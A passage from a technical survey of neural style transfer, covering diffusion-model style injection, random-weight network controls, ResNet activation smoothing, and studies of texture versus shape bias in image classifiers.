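Scaling and shifting also never changes how strongly two channels correlate. In the earlier example with blue paint and curved strokes, every channel had a mean of ½ and a standard deviation of ½, whether or not the blue patches coincided with the curves. If a photograph has the alternating pattern and a painting has the coinciding one, the formula leaves the photograph's activations unchanged, and its curves do not turn blue. Scaling and shifting doesn't copy the shape of a channel's distribution either. The painting's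 channel (4,4,4,4,9) has one strong response among weak ones, but the result (3,7,3,7) is evenly divided. Huang and Belongie mention both limitations and suggest that matching correlations or histograms might improve their pictures.

The formula also applies the same scale and shift at every position, so a face gets the same treatment as the sky behind it unless a user marks out regions by hand.

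### Style transfer in diffusion models

*AnyStyle* (Lai and Wang, 2026) describes text-to-image diffusion models as the dominant approach to style transfer today. A written description guides these models as they turn noise into an image. Most methods use self-attention, a type of layer in which positions exchange information.

In self-attention, the network computes a query, a key and a value vector for each position in the image. It compares the query at position i with the keys at all positions and converts the similarities into weights w_ij that add up to 1. The output at position i is the weighted average of the values, Σ_j w_ij v_j.

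StyleID, which much recent work builds on, takes queries from the photograph and keys and values from the painting. Suppose the painting has two positions, a sky with the value 10 and a rock with the value 2. If the query from a patch of sky in the photograph gives them the weights 0.9 and 0.1, the output is 0.9 · 10 + 0.1 · 2 = 9.2. A patch of cliff with the weights 0.2 and 0.8 gets 3.6. The style for sky can be drawn mostly from the painted sky and the style for rock mostly from the painted rock, which one scale and shift for the whole image can't do.

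To get the vectors, StyleID first runs the diffusion process backwards on both images to find the noise that would produce each of them. It then generates a new picture and, in six layers of the model's decoder, uses the painting's keys and values with the blended query

Q = γ · Q_photograph + (1 − γ) · Q_current,

where Q_current comes from the picture in progress and γ, which here has nothing to do with the scale in normalisation, is usually 0.75. A higher γ preserves more of the photograph. Channel statistics have not disappeared either, since StyleID also applies adaptive instance normalisation to the starting noise. *SCAdapter* (2025) likewise combines a variant of it with injected keys and values.

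Kulkarni (2026, *Scheduled Style Injection*) tested where in the model the photograph's queries matter most. In some runs γ fell from 0.75 to 0.375 across the six layers or across the 50 generation steps, and in others it rose by the same amount. Each of more than 35 configurations produced 800 pictures from 20 photographs and 40 paintings. The falling schedules beat the rising ones every time. The best one improved StyleID's score on ArtFID, which combines style match and content preservation, from 28.8 to 27.0 (lower is better).

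Rising and falling schedules use the same values in opposite order, so the order matters. Kulkarni attributes this to early layers and steps setting the layout, while later ones fill in texture. But the scores measure only the finished pictures. They show where StyleID's division works best, and the queries may still carry some information about style.

*TRACE* (October 2026) keeps the photograph's attention output and adds a scaled difference to it. This difference is calculated by subtracting a content-only output from one that combines style and content. *TRACE* assumes that what remains is style. The paper compares the method with a plain average of the outputs, which tests how to inject style but doesn't test that assumption.

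### Content and style in separate blocks

In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the separation more directly in Flux, a text-to-image model with 57 blocks of layers. The first 19 blocks process text and image separately, and the other 38 process them together. The group generated pictures from one prompt but gave selected blocks the text information from a second prompt, then checked which prompt each picture followed. The two prompts named different objects in the content test and different colours in the style test. Each test used ten pairs of prompts, with ten random starting points per pair. The percentages are the shares of pictures that followed the second prompt.

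| Blocks given the second prompt | Content changed | Style changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1–19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20–57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20–29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30–57 | 0% | 95% |

The division is clean, and because the group changed the input to one set of blocks at a time, it is evidence about what those blocks do. But changing a red object to a blue one is a narrow test of style. Brushwork might behave differently, and so might style taken from a picture instead of a word.

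Yang and colleagues also found signs of mixing when they applied the result. They trained LoRAs, small corrections to a model's weights, to store an image's content in the early joint blocks and its style in the later ones. With corrections only in blocks 20 to 29, objects often lost their identity or structure. Adding blocks 30 to 32 preserved the objects better but brought in more and more style. The group concluded that content leaks into style at blocks 30 and 31 and restricted the corrections there.

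Lai and Wang dispute the clean division between content and style, writing that it is "only partially valid in practice" and that the two remain entangled across layers. In their main experiment, the same model reconstructed a photograph with a mean squared error of 0.075 when it reused attention vectors recorded from the photograph, and 0.314 when it used a LoRA trained on the early joint blocks. This is a good reason to preserve content through attention, which their method does by reusing the photograph's queries. It is weaker evidence of entanglement, since a LoRA can reconstruct a photograph badly for other reasons, such as too little capacity or training.

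The two groups agree more than their conclusions suggest. Lai and Wang number only the joint blocks, so their style LoRA in blocks 11–38 is in blocks 30–57 by Yang and colleagues' numbering. Both findings could be true if the later blocks control most of the style but also carry some content.

### The place of VGG-based losses today

None of these diffusion methods uses VGG's content and style losses to make images. StyleID and Kulkarni's version of it use no loss because they only redirect attention inside a trained model. Methods that still require training, such as the LoRAs, train the model to reproduce a reference image from noise.

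Researchers still optimise images by backpropagation, now with newer networks. In *Attention Distillation*, Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025) calculate a loss from the self-attention features of a diffusion model and use its gradient to update the image, much as Gatys and colleagues did with VGG-19. They update the compressed version of the image that the diffusion model works on, rather than its pixels.

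VGG-19 is still used in evaluation. One of Kulkarni's four measures checks content by using VGG-19's features to compare how patches relate to each other in the photograph and in the result. Yang and colleagues judge their pictures with CLIP, DINO and a model that answers questions about images, so a good score doesn't mean that the Gram matrices match. The diffusion models act as strong image priors, so their results are poor evidence about the features of a classifier such as VGG-19, even when the blend is more convincing than anything from 2015.

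## What comes from training and what from architecture

A blended picture is evidence of what VGG-19 learned only if an untrained network can't produce a similar one. The usual control is a network with the same layers, filter sizes and channels but random weights. When Gatys and colleagues ran this control in their 2015 texture study, synthesis failed, and they concluded that the learned features were as crucial as the architecture. But the following year, two other studies produced good textures from random filters.

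### Textures from a single random layer

In *Texture Synthesis Using Shallow Convolutional Networks with Random Filters*, Ustyuzhaninov, Brendel and colleagues (2016) tested networks that were shallow as well as untrained. Two of the co-authors, Gatys and Bethge, had reported the failure that the group was now challenging. Most of the models had a single layer of 11×11 filters, each with 363 weights (121 pixels in three colours), followed by rectification. The group compared random filters with regular wave patterns and with filters calculated from ImageNet photographs. They used the 2015 search method.

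Random filters worked at least as well as filters calculated from photographs. The textures improved when the group used 3,267 filters instead of 363. The best model had 1,024 random filters in eight sizes, from 3×3 to 55×55 pixels. Its textures often rivalled those from the trained VGG-19 and sometimes looked better, particularly for brick walls and grids.

A short calculation helps to explain why the choice of filters matters so little. Leave out rectification for a moment, and let p_k be the list of 363 colour values in the patch at position k. Filter w_i then has the activation F_ik = w_iᵀp_k, and the Gram matrix is

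G_ij = Σ_k w_iᵀ p_k p_kᵀ w_j = w_iᵀ C w_j, with C = Σ_k p_k p_kᵀ.

C lists the summed products of all pairs of colour values within a patch and doesn't depend on the filters. If there are 363 filters and none is a weighted sum of the others, one can calculate C from G as well as G from C. Any such set, trained or random, therefore constrains the image in exactly the same way. Rectification breaks this equivalence. It is probably also why 3,267 filters work better than 363, since without it the extra filters would add no information.

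The group also tested whether Gram matrices from random filters can distinguish textures. They cut ten patches from each of ten textures and measured the distances between the patches' Gram matrices. The random models separated the patches by texture about as well as VGG-19 did. Raw pixel values did not separate them.

The random models' weakness is that their samples vary less. In some deeper random networks, the search even copied the source exactly. But some of VGG-19's trouble with regular patterns also seems to come from the search. For grids, samples from the random model had a lower VGG-19 loss than samples from a search that minimised this loss directly, so the direct search had failed to find a better solution that existed.

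Ustyuzhaninov and colleagues suggest that the random network failed in 2015 because the optimiser may have stopped too early. Optimisers usually stop once the gradient or the improvement in the loss falls below a fixed threshold. If random weights make the loss tiny from the beginning, the optimiser can stop at once and return the starting noise almost unchanged. The group multiplied the loss and its gradient by 10⁷ to prevent this. The published version of their study, *What Does It Take to Generate Natural Textures?* (2017), concludes that depth, pooling and training are all unnecessary for generating natural textures.

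### VGG-19 without training

A single-layer network with filters up to 55 pixels wide differs greatly from VGG-19. In *A Powerful Generative Model Using Random Weights for the Deep Image Representation*, He, Wang and Hopcroft (2016) kept the VGG-19 architecture, with average pooling, and drew the weights from a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 0.015. They suspected that the 2015 test had failed because the losses of the different layers were unbalanced.

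The style loss grows with the fourth power of the activations, because each Gram entry is a sum of products of two activations and the loss squares the differences between entries. In a layer with 64 input channels, each activation is a sum over 576 inputs. If the weights are random with a standard deviation of 0.015 and there are no biases, the layer multiplies the typical activation by 0.015 · √576 = 0.36, or by about 0.25 after rectification. One such layer therefore reduces the style loss roughly 240-fold. To give all layers a similar influence, He and colleagues calculated how strongly each layer's loss would change the pixels and divided the loss by the result.

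With this correction, the random network produced textures that the researchers describe as almost indistinguishable from the originals, though the trained VGG-19 was slightly better for neatly arranged patterns. The random network also rendered a photograph of a university in the styles of Van Gogh, Munch, Picasso, Matisse and Monet. The results were comparable to those of Gatys and colleagues, although the trained network's lines were a little smoother. The style experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because it took the content from conv2_2, a shallow layer that preserves a photograph almost completely, and added a penalty for rough images.

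Kun He and colleagues found that a random network did better than a trained one at inversion, which means reconstructing an image from a layer's activations. With random weights, they could reconstruct a photograph accurately from every convolutional and pooling layer. For conv5_1, 100 optimization steps with random weights gave a clearer picture than 2,000 steps with trained weights, and increasing the latter to 4,000 steps brought no improvement. From pool5, the trained network rarely reproduced even the contours.

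The clear reconstructions by Gatys and colleagues are not evidence of learning, since random filters preserve the image at least as well. But training does seem to cause the loss of detail in the deeper layers, because the same sequence of filtering, rectification and pooling loses much less detail with random weights. The trained layers may either discard the detail or make it harder for a search to recover.

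### Selected weights and purely random weights

He and colleagues built their network one layer at a time, selecting each layer's weights from several random draws. They reconstructed a reference photograph with each set of weights and kept the set with the smallest loss. In their 2021 study of ResNets, Wang and colleagues object that this selection makes the comparison with a trained network unfair. Du (2020), in *How Much Deep Learning does Neural Style Transfer Really Need?*, calls it a very weak form of training and points out that the smoothness penalty also differs from the one in the original method.

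The objection is correct but probably doesn't matter much, because the reference was one photograph of a monkey, and choosing among a few random draws can hardly produce detectors for fur or brushstrokes. He and colleagues also tried a VGG-19 with purely random weights on one photograph. It too reconstructed the image better than the trained network did, though less consistently than the network with selected weights.

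Du made a closer comparison by changing only the weights and biases. He started from the photograph, left out the content loss and matched Gram matrices in the first five convolutional layers. The quality depended heavily on the distribution of the random weights. A standard deviation of 0.15 worked better than the 0.015 chosen by He and colleagues, and a uniform distribution between −0.1 and 0.1 worked better still. Weights set randomly to either +0.1 or −0.1 did just as well.

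Du then restricted the trained network in the same way, replacing each weight with +0.1 if it was above its layer's average and with −0.1 otherwise. The result was visibly better than with random signs. The two networks have the same architecture and the same two weight values, so the improvement must come from the pattern of signs that training produced. This is one of the clearest signs that training contributes something to the style, although the evidence consists of example pictures and covers only early layers.

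Wang and colleagues used PyTorch's standard random initialisation, without any selection. For convolutional layers, it scales the random weights to the size of the layer. In a layer with 64 input and 64 output channels, the standard deviation is √(2/576), or about 0.059, which keeps the typical activation the same after rectification. This may be why they didn't need to rebalance the layers. In their examples, the random VGG-19 transferred colours, texture and strokes about as well as the trained one, but their survey of online participants did not compare the two directly.

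### ResNet and the effect of residual connections

ResNet-50 classifies images better than VGG-19 but is worse at style transfer. Its pictures are noisier and pick up mainly the painting's colours. With random weights, ResNet-50 fails to stylise the photograph at all.

ResNet-50 consists of blocks with residual connections. If F is the input to a block and R(F) is what the block's own filters compute from it, the output is

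F_new = ReLU(R(F) + F),

where ReLU stands for rectification. Wang and colleagues removed and added components to find out which ones cause the problem. They ran these comparisons with random weights:

| Network | Change | Stylised pictures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | None | Fails |
| NoResNet | ResNet-50 without residual connections | Much better, close to VGG-19 |
| Pseudo-VGG | NoResNet with 3×3 filters in the first layer, simpler blocks and max-pooling | Closer still to VGG-19 |
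| Pseudo-ResVGG | Pseudo-VGG with residual connections put back | Worst of all |

In the supplement, Wang and colleagues also added other parts of ResNet-50 to VGG-19, such as batch normalisation, a 7×7 first filter and 1×1 filters. These had much smaller effects. The problem disappears when they remove the residual connections and returns when they put them back, which is strong evidence that residual connections are the main cause in random networks. The evidence is less direct for trained networks, whose weights may cause additional problems.

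Wang and colleagues begin their explanation with the size of the activations. Each block adds R(F) to its input F, which has already been rectified and so can't be negative. If an activation is 5 and two blocks in a row each add 1, it grows to 7. Only a negative R(F) can reduce it, and they suggest that the weights that produce a large negative value in one channel tend to produce large positive values in others. When they followed activations through a network, new peaks appeared as old ones shrank. The largest values rose with depth, while many others were close to zero.

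The style loss squares differences, so a few large values can dominate it. Suppose four Gram entries in the painting are 100, 1, 1 and 1. A 10% error in the first adds 10² = 100 to the sum, but if the other three are all 0 in the generated image, they add only 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The search will therefore reproduce the dominant pattern and do little to match the rest.

Wang and colleagues measure how evenly the values are spread by their entropy. They first convert the activations into shares that add up to 1 with the softmax function,

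σ(F_ik) = exp(F_ik) / Σ_mn exp(F_mn),

and then calculate −Σ σ log σ. Four equal activations have the highest possible entropy. For (8,0,0,0), the shares are about 0.999, 0.0003, 0.0003 and 0.0003, and the entropy is less than 1% of the maximum. In random networks with residual connections, the entropy fell with depth, in some cases almost to zero. In networks without them it stayed much higher and fairly constant.

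### Smoothing the activations

As a remedy, Wang and colleagues propose smoothing the activations with the softmax function before calculating the content and style losses. The network itself does not change. In their online survey, participants chose the smoothed version of the trained ResNet-50 as closer to the painting in 83% of comparisons. They also preferred the smoothed ResNet-50 to the ordinary VGG-19 in 67% of comparisons.

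The group also used a trained VGG to measure the style loss of the finished pictures, averaged over 100 pairs of photographs and paintings. Lower values mean a closer match to the painting.

| Network used for stylisation | Trained | Trained, smoothed | Random | Random, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 25,000 | 24,000 | 39,000 | 37,000 |
| ResNet-50 | 38,000 | 23,000 | 1,800,000 | 34,000 |
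| Wide ResNet | 38,000 | 26,000 | 1,300,000 | 63,000 |
| Inception-v3 | 63,000 | 40,000 | 1,300,000 | 79,000 |

These figures are rough. Many of the standard deviations are larger than the averages, and the measure favours VGG, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the architectures differ greatly. Without smoothing, training reduces the loss by about a third for VGG-19 but almost 50-fold for ResNet-50. The random VGG-19 has about the same loss as the trained ResNet-50. How much training contributes to style transfer therefore depends on the architecture and on how the program calculates the loss.

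Smoothing clearly helps, but the evidence that it helps by spreading the activations more evenly is weaker. After the softmax, no value exceeds 1, so calculating the entropy with the same formula gives a high result almost automatically. For (8,0,0,0), the entropy rises from less than 1% to about 92% of the maximum, even though a single value still accounts for 99.9% of the total. The softmax can also make peaks larger relative to other values. Activations of 8 and 4 differ by a factor of 2, but after the softmax they differ by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

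Wang and colleagues mention that multiplying the activations by a small constant also works. In *Artistic Neural Style Transfer Algorithms with Activation Smoothing*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) tried a factor of 0.001 and report that, judging by eye, the pictures were similar to those made with the softmax. They also got similar results with two functions that flatten large values. The constant is the most informative of these remedies because it doesn't change the relative sizes of the Gram entries within a layer. Multiplying a layer's activations by c multiplies every Gram entry by c² and the layer's style loss by c⁴. The constant can therefore change only the balance between layers, the balance between content and style, and the size of the loss that the optimiser works with. Critics of the 2015 experiment had blamed settings of this kind, so ResNet's problem may have as much to do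 with the overall size of the activations as with their uneven distribution.

### Robust and non-robust features

Nakano had proposed a different explanation in 2019, based on a distinction that Ilyas and colleagues drew between robust and non-robust features. A non-robust feature helps predict the correct label, but a tiny change to the image, often one that people can't see, can make it indicate the wrong label. If a style loss depends on such features, the program can reduce the loss with changes that look like noise to a person. Ilyas and colleagues had found that VGG was worse than other architectures at picking up the non-robust features of ResNet-50. Nakano suggested that VGG's stylised pictures look right because the network picks up such features less well.

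He tested this idea by comparing an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one, since adversarial training discourages non-robust features. He tried several settings for each network and picked the best picture by hand. The adversarially trained network's pictures looked as good as VGG-19's at first, but on closer inspection they were noisier and had regular artefacts, especially when the search started from noise.

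Nakano himself raised an objection. AlexNet is more resistant to adversarial changes than VGG, but it had a reputation for poor style transfer. In their reply, Ilyas and colleagues report that AlexNet does work if the style loss uses its early layers, though with a checkerboard pattern. They also suggest that the robustness of the layers in the style loss matters more than that of the final prediction. Their measure for a layer f is

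R(f) = (average of the largest ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖) / (average of ‖f(x₁) − f(x₂)‖),

where x′ is a slightly changed version of x, and x₁ and x₂ are two different images. For example, if a small change can move the activations by 2 and two different photographs are typically 10 apart, R is 0.2. A low value means that the layer is robust.

By this measure, the first few layers of VGG-16 and AlexNet were almost as robust as those of the adversarially trained ResNet-50. When Ilyas and colleagues calculated the style loss from one layer at a time, the robust layers transferred style and the others generally did not. VGG and AlexNet failed with late layers alone, while the adversarially trained ResNet-50 transferred some style even with its last layer.

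Neither explanation covers all the results. The random ResNet-50 fails although no training has taught it non-robust features, and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 works although it still has all its residual connections. The explanations may describe related problems, since in both the program can reduce the loss without making the picture look more like the painting. Measuring R(f) in random networks and the peaks in the adversarially trained ResNet-50 would show how closely the two problems are connected.

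### Changing the image's coordinates

GoogLeNet poses a further problem for the explanation based on residual connections, because it has none but still stylises poorly with the usual method. The same is true of Inception-v3, which Wang and colleagues include among the networks with shortcuts. In *Differentiable Image Parameterizations*, Mordvintsev, Pezzotti and colleagues (2018) made style transfer work with GoogLeNet by changing only how the program represents the image it is optimising. They kept the network's architecture and trained weights.

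Normally the program adjusts the colour values of individual pixels. In the Fourier parameterisation, it adjusts the strengths of waves that together make up the image. Low-frequency waves form broad areas of light and dark, and high-frequency waves add fine detail. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so low frequencies are much stronger than high ones. The program scales the waves so that all frequencies have equal energy in the new coordinates.

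An image with two pixels is enough to see the effect. Let u be their common brightness and v the contrast between them, scaled by ½:

x₁ = u + v/2, x₂ = u − v/2.

If the loss has the derivatives g₁ and g₂ with respect to the two pixels, the chain rule gives g₁ + g₂ for u and (g₁ − g₂)/2 for v. With step size η, two different gradients lead to these changes:

- Smooth gradient (1,1): u falls by 2η and v stays the same, so both pixels fall by 2η.
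- Alternating gradient (1,−1): v falls by η and u stays the same, so x₁ falls by η/2 and x₂ rises by η/2.

If the program adjusted the pixels directly, both gradients would change each pixel by η. In the new coordinates, the smooth change is four times as large as the alternating one. The coordinates change how fast the search moves in each direction, but the program can still produce any pair of pixel values, and the loss for a given image is the same as before.

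Many networks produce checkerboard patterns in the gradient. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time. Its first positions cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7, so pixels 3 and 5 contribute to two activations but pixels 2, 4 and 6 to only one. This makes the gradient uneven even when the image is uniform. GoogLeNet has filters and pooling windows that overlap this way. VGG-19 largely avoids the problem because its filters move one pixel at a time and its pooling blocks don't overlap.

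Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert had described the method a year earlier in *Feature Visualization* (2017). They also measure the correlation between colour channels in the training photographs and remove it. They could not tell whether the new coordinates only speed up the search or also lead to different local optima. With ordinary coordinates, the pictures kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests a difference in speed. But the new coordinates also reduced high-frequency patterns with no other constraint, much as an image prior would.

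The GoogLeNet program also shifts, rotates and rescales the image by small random amounts before each step. Nakano suggests that these transformations disrupt non-robust features, which would reconcile the result with his explanation. But they can't account for all of the improvement, because going back to pixels gave worse pictures even with the transformations switched on.

GoogLeNet's trained features therefore contained enough information about style, but the usual search did not use it. An, Ma and Luo (2023) found in *Is Bigger Always Better?* that some more efficient networks can replace VGG-19 with comparable results.

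### What a random-weight control can rule out

Transferring colours, strokes and texture to a photograph, or reconstructing a photograph from a layer, requires a suitable architecture and loss but not training. An untrained VGG-19 can produce a blend similar to the trained network's, so a convincing blend from the trained network is not evidence for the original study's proposal that training separated content from style.

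Results that change when only the weights change are better evidence for learning. Examples include the fading detail in VGG-19's deep reconstructions and the advantage of trained over random signs. The difference between the ordinary and the adversarially trained ResNet-50 is another, although it shows the effect of how a network was trained, not whether it was trained. Lindsey and Issa's comparison of factorisation in trained and untrained networks is more direct than these because it measures activations instead of relying on judgments of pictures.

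It is harder to tell how much VGG-19's training contributed to the accuracy of the object classifier that Gatys and colleagues trained on its Gram matrices. The classifier was almost as accurate as the complete VGG-19, and random features seem unlikely to do nearly as well. Measuring the contribution would require training the same classifier on Gram matrices from a VGG-19 with random weights.

A successful control does not show that the trained and random networks have similar features. Two entirely different sets of filters can produce the same picture, as the calculation with C shows for filters without rectification. VGG-19 may well have learned features for eyes or fur that a stylised picture doesn't reveal.

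A failed control is even harder to interpret. The random VGG-19 tested in 2015 failed, but later random networks succeeded after researchers changed the size of the weights or the scale of the loss. Random ResNets also seemed to fail until Wang and colleagues smoothed their activations. Before concluding that a result requires training, researchers should rule out such problems by trying several weight distributions and checking that the search has converged. They also need to repeat the control for each architecture, because a result from VGG-19 doesn't carry over to ResNet-50, let alone to a vision transformer.

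## Blended images as a test of texture and shape reliance

A blended picture can serve as a test image for a classifier, although its look is poor evidence of what the classifier has learned. Style transfer can give a picture of a cat the skin texture of an elephant, and an experimenter can then run a classifier on the result. The label "cat" suggests that the network relied on shape, and "elephant" suggests that it relied on texture.

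A cue-conflict image has the shape of one object class and the texture of another. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made one from a photograph of a cat and a close-up of elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 labelled the cat photograph "tabby cat" with a probability of 71.1% and the skin "Indian elephant" with 81.4%. People still see a cat in the blend, but the network's top three predictions were Indian elephant (63.9%), indri (a kind of lemur, 26.4%) and black swan (9.6%).

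The group wanted to decide between two accounts of how these networks recognise objects. In the first, the layers combine edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. In the second, textures matter more than overall shape. The accuracy of a classifier that uses only Gram matrices supports the second account, as does the poor performance of standard networks on sketches. But sketches look very different from the photographs in the training set, so a network may fail on them just because they are unfamiliar. Cue-conflict images are closer to natural photographs.

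### How Geirhos and colleagues made and used the images

The group collected 160 photographs of single objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories. Five categories are animals (bear, bird, cat, dog and elephant), five are vehicles (airplane, bicycle, boat, car and truck), and six are everyday objects (bottle, chair, clock, keyboard, knife and oven). They also collected 48 texture images, three per category. For animals, these were mostly patches of skin or fur. For man-made objects, they showed many objects of the same kind, such as bottles side by side. They kept only source images that all four networks in the study classified correctly, because a network's classification of a blend would be hard to interpret if it misclassified the sources.

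For each of the 16 × 16 combinations of a shape category and a texture category, the researchers drew five random pairs of images and blended them using Gatys and colleagues' optimisation method. This gave 1,280 of the 7,680 possible blends. Eighty of these combine a category with itself, such as a bicycle shape with a bicycle texture, so the analysis excludes them and uses the other 1,200. The researchers did not select only the successful blends, and they note that a substantial fraction seemed hard for both people and networks to recognise.

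Ten participants judged the images in a laboratory. Each trial showed a fixation square for 300 milliseconds, the image, and a noise mask for 200 milliseconds, then gave participants 1.5 seconds to click one of 16 category icons. The image appeared for 300 milliseconds according to the main text and 200 according to the appendix, but only 200 fits the stated trial length of 2.2 seconds. The mask limits feedback processing in the brain, which makes the comparison with a single pass through a network fairer. Participants were told that there was no right or wrong answer. For the networks, the researchers mapped ImageNet's 1,000 classes to the same 16 categories, so that "tabby cat" counts as cat.

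### Shape bias and the answers it leaves out

If S is the number of answers that name the shape category and T the number that name the texture category, then

shape bias = S / (S + T).

| Observer | Shape decisions | Texture decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 95.9% | 4.1% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% | 57.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% | 68.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% | 82.8% |

The gap between people and networks is large, but the formula leaves out every answer that matches neither cue. Invented counts for 1,200 images show how much this can hide.

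| Invented network | Shape | Texture | Neither | Shape bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 720 | 240 | 240 | 75% |
| B | 60 | 20 | 1,120 | 75% |
| C before retraining | 120 | 480 | 600 | 20% |
| C after retraining | 120 | 80 | 1,000 | 60% |
| Random guessing | 75 | 75 | 1,050 | 50% |

A and B have the same shape bias, although B hardly recognises anything. C's shape bias triples with no additional shape answers because the network has become worse at recognising textures. Random guessing gives a shape bias of 50%, so damage to a texture-biased network can look like greater reliance on shape.

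*The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) compared a ResNet-50 trained on labels with one trained to detect how far an image had been rotated. Shape bias, the share of shape answers among those that named either the shape or the texture, was 21.9% for the label-trained network and 32.3% for the rotation-trained one. The rotation-trained network scored higher almost entirely because it named the texture less often, in 29.8% of all its answers compared with 48.2% for the label-trained network. The two networks named the shape about equally often, in 14.2% and 13.5% of all answers respectively.

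### Training on Stylized-ImageNet

Geirhos and colleagues built Stylized-ImageNet to find out whether the architecture forces networks to use texture. They used adaptive instance normalisation, a fast style transfer method, to give every ImageNet photograph the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434. An elephant might then have the surface of a Monet painting, so its texture no longer helps to identify it.

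"ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture" (Geirhos et al., 2019) used BagNets to test whether small patches are enough to classify an image. BagNets resemble ResNet-50, but their receptive fields are limited to a small patch. With 9×9-pixel patches, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ordinary ImageNet images, but for only 10.0% of stylised images, even after training on them. An ordinary ResNet-50 reached 79.0% on the stylised images. Small patches therefore often contain enough information to classify ordinary ImageNet images, but not stylised ones.

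Training ResNet-50 on Stylized-ImageNet raised its shape bias on the cue-conflict images from 22% to 81%, so the same architecture can favour either texture or shape. The effects on accuracy and robustness were more mixed. In the next table, the detection score measures how well a system built on the network finds objects in a different dataset. The corruption error summarises mistakes on images with 15 kinds of damage, such as noise, blur and fog, and lower is better.

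| Training of ResNet-50 | ImageNet accuracy | Detection score | Corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.1% | 70.7 | 76.7 |
| Stylized-ImageNet | 60.2% | 70.6 | 77.3 |
| Both | 74.6% | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| Both, then ImageNet again | 76.7% | 75.1 | 73.8 |

The network with the 81% shape bias lost 16 points of accuracy, although increasing shape bias improves accuracy and robustness according to the paper's subtitle. The network that gained accuracy, by 0.6 points, was trained on both stylised and ordinary images and then again on ordinary ones. The network trained only on stylised images did better than the ordinary one on almost all of a separate set of distortions, including noise and low contrast, but not on blur. Its overall corruption error was no lower, partly because it also made more mistakes on undamaged images. Mixed training helped most, but possibly by adding variety rather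 than by making the network prefer shape.

Later results don't support a general link between shape bias and accuracy either. Among 16 high-performing architectures that Hermann and colleagues trained with the same settings, those with a higher shape bias were more accurate. When they used only ResNet-50 and varied how they altered the training images, accuracy generally fell as shape bias rose.

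### Cropping, blur and unused shape information

Hermann and colleagues investigated why ordinary training produces texture bias. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 from scratch on images whose shape and texture conflicted, with one or the other as the correct label. One set consisted of large letters built from small copies of another letter, so the two tasks were equally difficult in principle. Both networks learned to identify the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones. The researchers concluded that the bias comes from training on ImageNet rather than from a built-in preference of convolutional networks.

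Part of the cause is that training programs usually cut a random piece out of each photograph, sometimes only 8% of its area, and enlarge it to the full size. A small piece of a dog shows fur but not the dog's outline. When Hermann and colleagues cropped only from the centre, ResNet-50's shape bias rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, while its accuracy fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

They then went back to random crops and added changes that resemble natural variation in what people see. Each row of the table includes the changes from the rows above it.

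| Changes to training | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the area | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
| Stronger changes, longer training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

Here the share of shape answers more than tripled, so the higher bias does reflect better use of shape. A network can therefore become shape-biased without training on stylised pictures. Replacing convolution with self-attention had little effect, giving a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for an ordinary ResNet-50 trained the same way.

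The networks also contain more information about shape than they use in their classifications. Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet after its ImageNet training and fitted linear classifiers to the activations of its last convolutional layer. These classifiers identified the shape of a cue-conflict image in 77.9% of cases and the texture in 65.6%, where chance is about 6%. Accuracy for shape declined through the fully connected layers that follow. In ResNet-50, classifiers fitted to the activations before the final pooling step were more accurate for texture (80.9%) than for shape (66.2%). The classifiers were trained on labeled cue-conflict images, so their accuracy shows that the information is available, but not that the original network uses it.

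### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, reject the whole set-up. A network might follow the more conspicuous cue in a conflict and still depend on the other one in ordinary photographs. They also make three more specific objections:

- The texture in a cue-conflict image brings colour and pieces of contour with it.
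- Style transfer covers the background as well as the object, so the texture occupies far more of the picture than the shape does.
- The icons on the response screen are silhouettes, which may nudge an unsure participant towards shape.

They weakened one cue at a time, instead of setting cues against each other, and measured the loss of accuracy. Their 800 photographs came from the same 16 categories, 50 each, and were mostly those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. To disrupt global shape, they cut each photograph into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6×6 grid disrupted local shape too. They reduced texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but largely preserves edges, and removed colour by converting the images to grey. Twenty participants saw each image for 200 milliseconds, then chose a written category name or pressed a "not clear" button. A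 network's answer counted as correct only if the category received a probability above 0.5.

The figures give the accuracy on altered images as a percentage of the accuracy on the originals.

| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
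| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | 94.9% | 64.7% | 92.5% | 96.9% |
| Vision transformer | 93.0% | 63.6% | 92.1% | 97.7% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

The standard ResNet-50 kept about 80% of its accuracy when texture was reduced but less than 30% when local shape was disrupted. Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape, and that better training can greatly reduce this dependence. They also found that networks of the same design depended more on colour in medical images and more on texture in aerial and satellite images.

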